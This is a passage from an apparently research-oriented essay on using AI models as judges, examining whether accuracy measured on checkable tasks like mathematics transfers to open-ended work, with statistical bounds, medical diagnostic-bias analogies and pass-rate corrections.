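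Yeadon and colleagues looked for right answers with faulty reasoning in 237 solutions that three models wrote to physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. They counted any false claim as an error, so some of these may be harmless slips. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of the solutions with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer. The comparable share in the physics study is 22% (24 of the 107 solutions with an error). These errors matter to someone marking a proof or teaching a student, even if someone who only wants the final number can ignore them.

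### How far checks can spread

Defenders of the second step can reply that automatic checks keep improving. Lu and colleagues describe several new kinds. One runs a model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Another limits which files a patch may change and by how much. A third uses a language model to change the names in a test to match those in the patch and then runs the test as usual, which handles cases like `get_annotation`.

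Formal proof checkers such as Lean can also check mathematical proofs automatically, if the proofs are written in the checker's language. The program verifies every inference, so nobody has to judge the logic. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and the surrounding material can be faulty. Xin cites an audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that produced 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks.

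The reply is a good one for properties that someone can specify precisely, but each new check takes time to build. The maintainers who built FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. Even then, Lu and colleagues use tests for what a program can check and a language model for qualities such as readability. Better checks have reduced the need for judges in coding and mathematics but not removed it, and they have barely reduced it in medical advice.

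### Where judges do the work

Research papers give a rough picture of where AI judges are used. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only about a third of the 2025 papers that used an AI judge, or 16% of all papers that year, compared it with human ratings.

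Judges spread quickly in work on dialogue, summarisation and question answering, but were rare in machine translation until 2025. The second step would predict this pattern, because translation researchers have long relied on programs that compare a translation with a reference version. However, Yang and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs a program can verify, such as code, so their survey shows that judges are common in open-ended work but does not show that they are rarer in the excluded tasks.

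Several widely used benchmarks depend on judges. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides benchmarks into "answer-verifiable" ones, such as the mathematics set MATH-500, and "judgment-intensive" ones, such as WildBench, which consists of real user requests, Arena-Hard, a set of challenging prompts, and WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing. HealthBench also uses judges, who grade replies to health questions against rubrics. How closely such grading matches expert opinion is a separate question.

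Kim and colleagues also count IFEval as judgment-intensive, despite its automatic checks. AI judges do not grade all open-ended work. OpenAI uses trained reviewers to grade GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, and describes this approach as resource-intensive.

Judges have a larger role in training. In a method called Rubrics as Rewards, which Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe and try to improve, the judge receives a question q, a response o and a rubric r, and returns a score:

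$$R(q, o, r) = \pi_{\text{judge}}(q, o, r) \in [0, 1]$$

Suppose a model writes three short stories from one prompt and the judge scores them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The version of reinforcement learning that Motwani and colleagues use subtracts the average from each score, leaving +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Without using an answer key or human rating, training then makes the first story more likely and the third less likely.

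When Motwani and colleagues trained a small model on fiction with a fixed rubric, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's win rate against its original version levelled off at around 55–65%. In their own method, the judge compares stories in pairs and adds criteria to the rubric one at a time. With this method, the win rate reached about 75% after 1,300 training steps. A different AI judge, GPT-5.2, picked the winners, but human evaluators also preferred the newly trained model in 70.5% of comparisons.

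Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) support the second step more directly in *Writing-Zero*. They describe a range of tasks from mathematics and coding, through questions with less structured answers, to creative writing and long conversations. They trained a judge to compare pieces of writing and used it only for writing, because rules can assess tasks with definite answers more directly and reliably.

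But proofs again show that a task's subject doesn't determine whether it needs a judge. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to prove difficult theorems, evaluates five prompts for AI graders. One prompt has the grader score each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme written for that problem.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Data on chatbot use may suggest how much work falls to judges. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, three-quarters of conversations concern practical guidance, seeking information or writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts practical guidance at about 29% of messages and seeking information at 24%. Computer programming makes up only 4.2%, according to the newsletter forklightning. Motwani and colleagues cite 56.4% for open-ended generation, which includes advice,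 explanations and creative writing.

The pattern seems to have lasted into 2026. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that work with images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages but still ranked behind the same three uses.

These figures show that people want a lot of open-ended help, but they are a poor guide to what judges do, partly because they leave out much professional work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that its data cover only consumer plans and exclude the company's coding product, Codex, and its business and education products. A message's topic also doesn't determine whether the answer can be checked. A request for information may have a single right answer, and tutoring, which accounts for about 10% of messages, may involve a sum or an essay.

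More importantly, most conversations never need a verdict, because the user just reads the reply and moves on. A million users could ask for recipes without a judge comparing any of the replies. Developers decide what to send to a judge, and one prompt can generate many verdicts. For example, comparing every pair among 16 stories takes 120 comparisons. A count of verdicts by task would be a better guide, but neither the usage data nor the survey by Yang and colleagues provides one.

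### The second step, reworded

A judge adds little when a reliable automatic check is available at the time of the decision and covers everything the decision depends on. Training a model on sums with known answers meets both conditions. For a choice among answers to a new question, a reliable check usually isn't available in time. For merging code or marking a proof, the check usually covers only part of what the decision depends on, and for medical advice, the check is both unavailable in time and incomplete.

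JudgeBench resembles one job for which developers do need judges, picking the right answer when nobody has an answer key. A high score on CodeJudgeBench largely means that a judge can predict which program will pass its unit tests, which is useful when a developer has no tests. A developer who has tests can run them, and needs a judge to find the passing patches that a maintainer would reject. CodeJudgeBench does not measure that, even though both jobs involve code.

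## What a score on checkable tasks can say about other tasks

A company that uses one judge for several kinds of work wants to know how accurate the judge is across all of it. That overall figure is an average in which each kind of task counts according to how often it comes up. If kind k makes up a share $w_k$ of the work, and the judge gets a share $A_k$ of those cases right, then

$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

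Suppose 30% of the cases are checkable and the judge gets 90% of them right. The other 70% are open-ended, and it gets 62% of those right. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.62 = 0.704$$

Taking the 90% as the judge's accuracy on everything would overstate it by almost 20 points. A verdict on an open-ended case counts as right if it matches a standard the company accepts, such as the majority view of a panel of experts. If the experts split evenly, there is no right verdict, so the calculation excludes the case.

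Usually the company doesn't have the 62%. If it knows nothing about the open-ended cases, the judge could be wrong on all of them or right on all of them, so

$$0.27 \leq A \leq 0.97$$

The econometrician Charles Manski applies the same reasoning to surveys in which some people don't answer. He explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that the range is exactly as wide as the unobserved share, which is 0.70 here. Testing the judge on another 10,000 mathematics problems would make the 90% estimate more precise, but the range would stay 0.70 wide.

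Only assumptions or new kinds of data can narrow the range of possible overall accuracy. A common assumption is that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, which would put overall accuracy at 90%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is particularly doubtful for AI judges, because the open-ended cases are a different kind of task, which is why they lack labels.

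Weaker assumptions give a wider range. If the judge does at least as well as a coin flip on open-ended pairs, and no better than it does on checkable ones, its overall accuracy is between 62% and 90%. Even these assumptions could fail. A judge that always prefers the longer response would do worse than a coin flip if the experts mostly preferred shorter ones.

### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

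When a test and a job contain the same kinds of task in different proportions, there is a standard remedy. Suppose a test is 80% exam questions and 20% code, while the job is half of each. Researchers can count each exam question 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each coding item 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted score then estimates accuracy on the job. In general, the weight for an item x is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

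where $p_t(x)$ is how common such items are in the job (the target) and $p_s(x)$ is how common they are in the test (the source).

If the job includes essays and the test has none, calculating the weight for an essay requires dividing by zero, and there is no labelled essay to count more heavily. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states formally that every item that can occur in the target must have at least some minimum probability in the source. Researchers can leave essays out of the target, but the company would then learn only how accurate the judge is on everything else. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that remedies of this type typically change the population that the estimate describes.

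Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tried reweighting on real judges. They had eight small models estimate the probability that an answer was correct on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code, exam questions and summaries. They then used labels from one kind of task to adjust each judge's probabilities, and applied the adjustment to another kind. A program did the reweighting by comparing the wording of the questions and giving more weight to items from the first kind of task that resembled those from the second.

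The program distinguished the two sets of questions almost perfectly, so no source item resembled the target much more than any other, and the weights came out nearly equal. The average error, measured as the squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), was 0.362 both with and without reweighting. In artificial data that Afrin and Shihab built to overlap, the same program cut the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as ideal weights did. The real tasks had too little overlap for reweighting to help, even though most of them were checkable.

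Researchers could instead describe items by features that both kinds of task share, such as length, topic and difficulty. They could then use the judge's score on economics exam questions to estimate its accuracy on an essay on inflation. Afrin and Shihab make claims only about the description they used, so this might produce usable weights. But the estimate would be right only if the judge were as accurate on the essay as on exam questions with the same features, which is what the company wanted to find out.

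Collecting more open-ended responses without labels does not help either. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple case in which every response looks the same to the judge and gets the same score. Researchers would see identical data whether a quarter of the responses were good or three-quarters were. Any estimate they made of the probability that a response is good would therefore be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two situations.

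### A different mix and a different standard

Reweighting also assumes that the right verdict on an item stays the same wherever the item appears. Statisticians call it "covariate shift" when only the mix of items changes, and "conditional shift" when the right verdict on the same item changes.

For example, RewardBench 2's question about the word "politics" has an emoji rule, under which a bad explanation with every required emoji beats a good one that misses an emoji. A reader who mainly wants to understand the word would prefer the good explanation. A judge that picks the bad one is therefore correct on the test, even though that would be the wrong choice between the same two texts for this reader.

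Afrin and Shihab simulated an extreme version by keeping a judge's scores the same but reversing how they related to correctness. The error was 0.314 without reweighting, 0.313 with it and 0.314 with ideal weights.

Moving from mathematics to essays usually changes both the mix of responses and the standard for judging them. The responses are longer and cover new topics, and a good verdict depends on judgement and style as well as correctness. Researchers can deal with the new topics by labelling facts in the new material, as Malik and colleagues did for everyday questions. To deal with the new standard, they first have to decide what a right verdict is. If reweighting fails, they can't tell from that alone which change was responsible, because a lack of overlap is enough to make it fail.

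### Spectrum bias and verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have faced similar problems with diagnostic tests, which they describe by sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that both figures may be falsely high unless a study includes a broad enough range of sick and healthy people. They thought avoiding such problems might have prevented the early optimism about the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer, and the disappointment that followed.

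This problem became known as spectrum bias. A study that compares people with advanced tumours to healthy volunteers uses easy cases, whereas a clinic sees people with early tumours and people with other illnesses. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants. Accuracy, measured as an odds ratio, was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without them.

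Tests of judges can have the same problem if researchers drop the items on which their labelling models disagree, as Malik and colleagues did. To illustrate the bias, *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* similarly excluded 241 blood samples with intermediate antibody levels and kept 615 clear-cut ones.

In medicine, the usual worry is that trying a diagnostic test on a narrow range of patients makes it look more accurate than it is. A narrow range of questions can also make an AI judge look less accurate than it is. JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, so a judge may well score higher on ordinary exam questions than on JudgeBench.

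*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* prefers the term "spectrum effect" because a test's performance varies between groups of patients. A judge's score also varies between groups of tasks. The score can be accurate for the tasks in the test, and the mistake is applying it to other tasks.

Verification bias arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis in only some patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* describes the usual example, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers among the rest.

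Suppose 100 men test positive for cancer and 900 test negative. Doctors biopsy 80 of the positives and find 40 cancers, and biopsy 90 of the negatives and find 3. Among the men who had a biopsy, the test caught 40 of 43 cancers, a sensitivity of 93%. A correction by Begg and Greenes assumes that men without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied men with the same test result. That gives 50 cancers among the 100 positives and 30 among the 900 negatives, so sensitivity falls to 50/80, or 63%. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86% and barely changed its specificity.

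The lack of labels for open-ended work resembles verification bias in medicine, which arises when only some patients have their test results checked. The correction for that bias requires some verified patients with each test result. It cannot be applied here because researchers would need some labelled open-ended cases, and a test made up of checkable tasks has none. The labels are also missing for a different reason. Doctors decide whom to biopsy largely from the test result, while researchers choose tasks before the judge has given any verdict. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if verification depends only on the test result, the estimated share of positive results that are correct is still accurate. If verification also depends on other facts about the patient, as it depends on the kind of task when researchers test judges, that estimate is affected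 too.

A more basic difference is that a man with no biopsy either has prostate cancer or doesn't, and a biopsy could usually settle which, but no procedure could settle in the same way which of two good essays is better. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, by Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, discusses two other problems that are the closest medical parallels. In differential verification bias, different patients get different reference tests. In imperfect gold standard bias, the reference test itself makes mistakes. A study that uses answer keys for mathematics and human votes for essays could have both problems, but even these parallels hold only if there is a correct answer about which essay is better, as there is about whether a patient has a disease.

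### What might transfer

A judge's score on checkable tasks can support three predictions about open-ended ones: that the judge will be about as accurate, that it will still be better than other judges, or, if it scored badly, that it will do badly again. Evidence for one prediction is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The level of accuracy is the least likely to stay the same, because it can change a lot even between exam subjects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Each judge saw a model's reasoning without its final letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. For a judge, sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Guessing gives an average of 50% for the two. These are the figures for answers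 by the model Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Subject | Mistral Large: sensitivity / specificity | Average | Gemma 4 31B: sensitivity / specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95% / 57% | 76% | 92% / 75% | 84% |
| Biology | 99% / 40% | 69% | 98% / 55% | 76% |
| Law | 84% / 34% | 59% | 85% / 64% | 74% |
| Engineering | 65% / 80% | 72% | 51% / 92% | 71% |

Mistral Large's average was 17 points lower in law than in mathematics, although both sets have answer keys and the same format. The type of mistake also varied by subject. In law the judge accepted most wrong answers, while in engineering it rejected a third of the right ones. Some specificity figures are uncertain by up to 11 points either way, but that is too little to explain the gap between 34% and 80%.

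The ranking of the judges was more stable than their scores. Gemma 4 31B was ahead in mathematics, biology and law, and the two judges were about level in engineering, so choosing between them on mathematics alone would have worked well for the other subjects. Two judges and four exam subjects are limited evidence, but rankings might carry over to other tasks better than scores do, because the order stays the same if every judge loses, say, 20 points on essays.

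The ranking of judges changes when some lose much more accuracy than others on open-ended tasks. Suppose a second judge gets 80% of the checkable cases right and 70% of the open-ended ones. It scores 10 points lower than the judge in the opening example on any test with correctness labels, but its overall accuracy is higher, at 73% compared with 70.4%.

A bad result can be more informative than a good one. Suppose 40% of the comparisons between research reports turn on a factual error, and a judge can do no better than guess at factual errors. Even if it is perfect on everything else, its accuracy on the reports will be at most

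$$0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 1 = 0.80$$

If the judge instead catches every factual error, we know only that its accuracy is at least 40%, since it might be wrong on all the other comparisons. So a judge that fails on facts can't be excellent overall, but one that succeeds on them could still be poor.

A low score on checkable tasks is a reason to reject a judge for another task only if the judge failed for a reason that also matters there. PandaLM did badly on JudgeBench largely because it declared so many ties, which might not matter in a job that asks for a separate mark for each response. A judge that can't follow competition mathematics may still be good at assessing the tone of a condolence letter. The case for rejecting a judge is much stronger if it missed simple false statements and the job is grading medical advice.

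### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

If a judge's error rates did transfer, developers could use them to correct its results. Suppose a judge passes or fails each response, and a developer wants to know what share of the responses are really good. Let q be the share that the judge passes and p the share that are good. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. The judge passes most of the good responses and some of the bad ones:

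$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires the judge to do better than guessing, so that the denominator is above zero.

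Suppose the judge passes 60% of a model's responses. On checkable tasks, its sensitivity was 0.95 and its specificity 0.90. The corrected figure is

$$p = \frac{0.60 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.50}{0.85} \approx 59\%$$

The correction hardly changes the result, and the developer may feel reassured. But if the judge's specificity on the target task is really 0.60, then

$$p = \frac{0.60 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.55} \approx 36\%$$

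In a batch of 1,000 responses, the judge passes 600 either way. With the higher specificity, about 559 of those are good and 41 are bad. With the lower specificity, about 345 are good and 255 are bad. The developer can't tell from the pass rate which case applies. If specificity were 0.40, the judge would pass 60% of a batch that contained no good responses. Mistral Large's specificity in law was below 0.40.

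Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at ICML in 2026, and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the judge's error rates. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, they used 10% of the comparisons to estimate the judge's error rates and then estimated six models' win rates on the rest. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. In this experiment, the comparisons used to estimate the error rates were a random sample of the same votes, so the estimates were bound to be about right for the rest.

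Lee and colleagues also say that their estimate remains unbiased under "distribution shift", by which they mean that the share of good responses can differ between the labelled set and the target. In their simulation, half of the target responses were good, while the share in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. The corrected estimate stayed accurate, and the other methods they compared became biased. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets, so this result doesn't solve the transfer problem. They acknowledge that the two rates may not stay the same if factors such as response length, style or prompt type affect the judge differently, and moving from mathematics to medical advice changes all three.

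Fiedler's figures show that error rates from one task may not correct a judge's score on another. Mistral Large accepted 70% of Qwen's law answers, although only 31% were right. Putting the judge's error rates from mathematics into the formula gives 52%, which removes less than half of the error. The correction is valid when the error rates come from labelled answers on the target task. The error rates from law give 22%, with an interval from 0% to 50%. That interval contains the true figure but is very wide, because the judge could barely tell right law answers from wrong ones.

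Borrowed error rates can also make a judge's results less accurate. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the error rates for Qwen's answers, the gap grew to 33 points. The same judge, on the same subject, had accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

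Researchers sometimes have to use error rates measured on one kind of item for another kind. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used a judge to find similar comments among 65,704 pairs. The labelled pairs all involved AI reviewers, so the researchers had no error rates for pairs of comments by two people. They assumed the same rates applied to those pairs, and called this assumption "plausible but untested".

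A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for early COVID-19 tests, whose accuracy nobody knew exactly. In the example above, a developer who is confident that specificity is between 0.60 and 0.90 can report that between 36% and 59% of the responses are good. But the developer needs evidence for those limits, and a score in mathematics does not provide it.

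Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's pass rate without using sensitivity and specificity. If the judge passes 60% of a labelled sample and people pass 50% of it, the developer subtracts 10 points from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled cases. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction. However, their analysis assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the developer wants to know about.

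Both corrections therefore need labels from the target task. If the target includes several kinds of task, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates for each kind separately and combining the corrected results, which requires labels for every kind. Even a few labels from the target task can help. When Afrin and Shihab adjusted judges' probabilities with labels from a different task, the probabilities became less accurate in 34% of cases. With the same method and just 16 labels from the target task, this happened in 12% of cases.

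## Whether checking an answer and appraising open-ended work use the same skill

Step 3 of the argument is only that a judge's accuracy may differ between kinds of task. How likely that is depends on how judges reach their verdicts. If a judge evaluates a mathematics solution in much the same way as an essay, its accuracy on one should be a good guide to its accuracy on the other.

### The case that correctness comes first

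The best argument for transfer rests on Tan and colleagues' ranking, which puts following the instruction first, correctness second and style last. If they are right, correctness is part of quality in every task that involves facts or reasoning. A parent asking about a child's fever is better off with a curt reply with the right dose than a kind one with the wrong dose. A judge that doesn't know the right dose will sometimes pick the kind reply, even if it has good taste. On this view, JudgeBench tests the hardest part of the job, because instruction-following and style are easier to judge.

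Some evidence suggests that correctness matters across many kinds of task. Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets, with about 78% of the pairs from datasets of preference labels. They asked 21 AI judges which response in each pair had the more correct final answer. Choosing that response matched the dataset's own label more often than chance in all 17 datasets. Choosing the wordier response matched the label 79% of the time in Nectar, a set of AI preferences, but only 27% of the time in the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, so a preference for wordier responses helps on some tasks and hurts on others. However, the judges gave a consistent answer about final-answer correctness for only about 35% of pairs, and many of the others may have had no final answer to compare.

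The ranking works best when each response is either right or wrong. Suppose one research report answers the question well but gets a minor date wrong, while another contains no errors because it says very little. Applied strictly, the ranking places the second report higher, and few readers would agree. When some errors matter more than others, a judge has to weigh them against a response's merits, and the ranking doesn't include a way to do that.

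### Solving the problem and comparing answers

On a checkable task, the judge can also take a shortcut by solving the problem itself. When comparing two answers to 17 × 24, it can calculate 408 and pick the response with that answer without reading the working. A judge could write its own essay about the atomic bomb too, but a response would not be worse just because it made a different argument.

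Tan and colleagues looked at how closely judging follows solving by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions directly as well as judge the pairs:

| Model | All questions: solving | All questions: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
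| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Each model's overall scores for solving and judging were within seven points of each other, and the models ranked in the same order on both. All four solved coding problems better than they judged solutions, but in mathematics they were better at judging. GPT-4o, for example, scored 75% as a judge of mathematics and 59% as a solver. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors are easier to spot in mathematics than in code.

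Guessing is right more often with two responses to choose from than with ten options, so similar percentages don't imply equal skill. Averages for four models from 2024 also can't show whether a judge succeeds on the same questions it can solve.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on individual questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is what the accounts should show on 31 December for a two-year telephone lease that starts on 1 April and costs $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. Only $3,000 has been paid, so the accounts must also show $4,875 still owed.

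The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-bench. They rewrote the reference answers to these questions because GPT-4 had written the originals, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models then answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting any response with a mistake as wrong. The professionals who had written the finance questions marked the responses to them. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

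Five of the six models also served as judges, choosing between one right and one wrong response. They did this with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human-written one. Since the annotators had marked the judges' own answers too, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

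$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a judge that agrees with the annotators 90% of the time has a kappa of 0.80. A kappa of 0 means the judge agrees with them no more often than expected by chance.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer | Could not answer: human reference |
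|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the annotators much less on questions it could not answer itself. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on such questions from 0.30 to 0.83, close to the 0.92 it reached on questions it could answer. So GPT-4o's low agreement came mostly from lacking the right answer, rather than from trouble following the responses to harder questions.

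The judges also relied heavily on whatever reference they were given. Krumdick and colleagues edited some human-written references to give a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa across the judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. It was 0.61 with GPT-4o's own references, once people had confirmed they were correct, and 0.69 with human-written ones. The correctness of a reference therefore affected kappa more than whether a person had written it.

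This remedy is much weaker for essays. An expert's essay on the atomic bomb could help a judge check dates and casualty figures, but another good essay might reach the opposite conclusion. A judge that marked responses down for departing from the expert's essay would make mistakes.

An essay also makes many separate claims, which a judge can check one by one. Checking them resembles a correctness test but requires knowledge of the subject. A high score on mathematics pairs suggests that a judge can do the mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge can check claims about treating a fever. Fiedler's results for law and mathematics showed that accuracy can vary widely even between exam subjects.

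### Right verdicts without checking

An AI judge might not check an answer even when it could. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight models answer questions from three mathematics datasets and judge one another's answers. Given two answers, the judge had to say whether both, neither or only one was right, and if only one, which.

When only one answer was right, the verdict depended heavily on which model had written it. The best judges' accuracy was sometimes close to 100% when the right answer came from the much stronger model, but often below 20% when it came from the weaker one. Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favour stronger models, possibly because those models write more convincingly. They also predicted 70–75% of verdicts from simple features of the wording, such as sequences of nouns and verbs.

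Neither result proves that the judges ignored the mathematics. A judge that solved every problem itself would also side with the stronger model whenever it made the same mistake as that model. Wording could predict verdicts because models that write in a certain way are also right more often. But if judges partly rely on how competent a response sounds, some of their accuracy in mathematics comes from a habit that could mislead them when they judge essays. JudgeBench largely avoids this problem by taking both responses in a pair from the same model.

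### Agreeing on the qualities but not on the winner

To appraise open-ended work, a judge has to notice each response's qualities and decide how much each one matters. Cao and colleagues studied these two steps separately. They had 21 judges pick the better response in each of their 50,013 pairs and, in separate prompts, say which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted an answer only if it was the same both times.

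The main analysis leaves out two small judges that chose the second response about 80% of the time. When two of the remaining 19 judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Including all 21 judges lowers the 85.9% figure to 83.6%.

In one pair of responses to a question about the best home workout, the first says that it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, while the second lists exercises such as squats and chin-ups. Eight judges preferred the first response and 11 preferred the second. But all 19 rated the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated the first more insightful.

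Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted in a judge's verdicts. For attribute k, let $d_k$ be 1 if the judge says that response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge gives no consistent answer. The estimated probability that the judge prefers A is

$$\Pr(A) \approx \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\Big)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of attribute k, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The weights describe a pattern in the verdicts, and the judge need not actually calculate anything like this sum.

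Each judge's weights were similar when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data, but the weights differed between judges, whose average correlation was 0.61. The differences remained when the researchers gave every judge the same attribute comparisons, based on the majority view. In that analysis, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, as Tan and colleagues recommend. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, which contradicts their ranking.

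Agreement was much lower on attributes that concern errors. These figures include all 21 judges:

| Attribute | Agreement when judges chose the same winner | Agreement when they chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| Warmth | 90.8% | 86.0% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |
| Internal consistency | 79.1% | 59.6% |

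Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time, so 64.2% agreement is not much better than chance. Two judges can weigh warmth differently without either being wrong, but if they disagree about which response is more accurate, at least one of them is normally mistaken. Many disagreements about the winner may therefore come from missed errors, which supports Tan and colleagues' case for testing correctness. But a judge could also prefer a response for other reasons and then tend to call it accurate.

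The high overall agreement also has limits. When judges chose different winners, both gave a consistent answer on only 22% of attribute comparisons. With a single answer per question, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7% of the time, so agreement was no longer higher on attributes. In another analysis, the fitted weights predicted a judge's own verdicts 82% of the time. Substituting another judge's attribute comparisons lowered this to 74%, while substituting another judge's weights lowered it only to 80%. Cao and colleagues caution that the two substitutions are not equally large changes, but judges clearly differ in both their attribute comparisons and the weight they give each attribute.

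Adjusting the weights can still make a judge more useful. When Cao and colleagues kept the attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, agreement rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points on the 11 preference datasets but fell by 2.4 points on JudgeBench. New weights can't supply an answer that the judge failed to work out, though fitting 87 weights to only 463 pairs may also have caused some of the loss. Agreement rose by 7.8 points on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, probably in part because the shorter response was usually the correct one there and the new weights could favour it.

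### Two answers about a stand mixer

Another pair from the same dataset shows what a correctness test would miss. Someone asks whether to buy a KitchenAid stand mixer with a tilting head or one that lifts the bowl. Response A recommends the bowl-lift model because it is sturdier, and warns that vibration can loosen the pin in the tilting model, especially with bread dough. Response B, from someone who has owned both, recommends the tilting head because it is hard to get a spatula around the bowl of the bowl-lift model.

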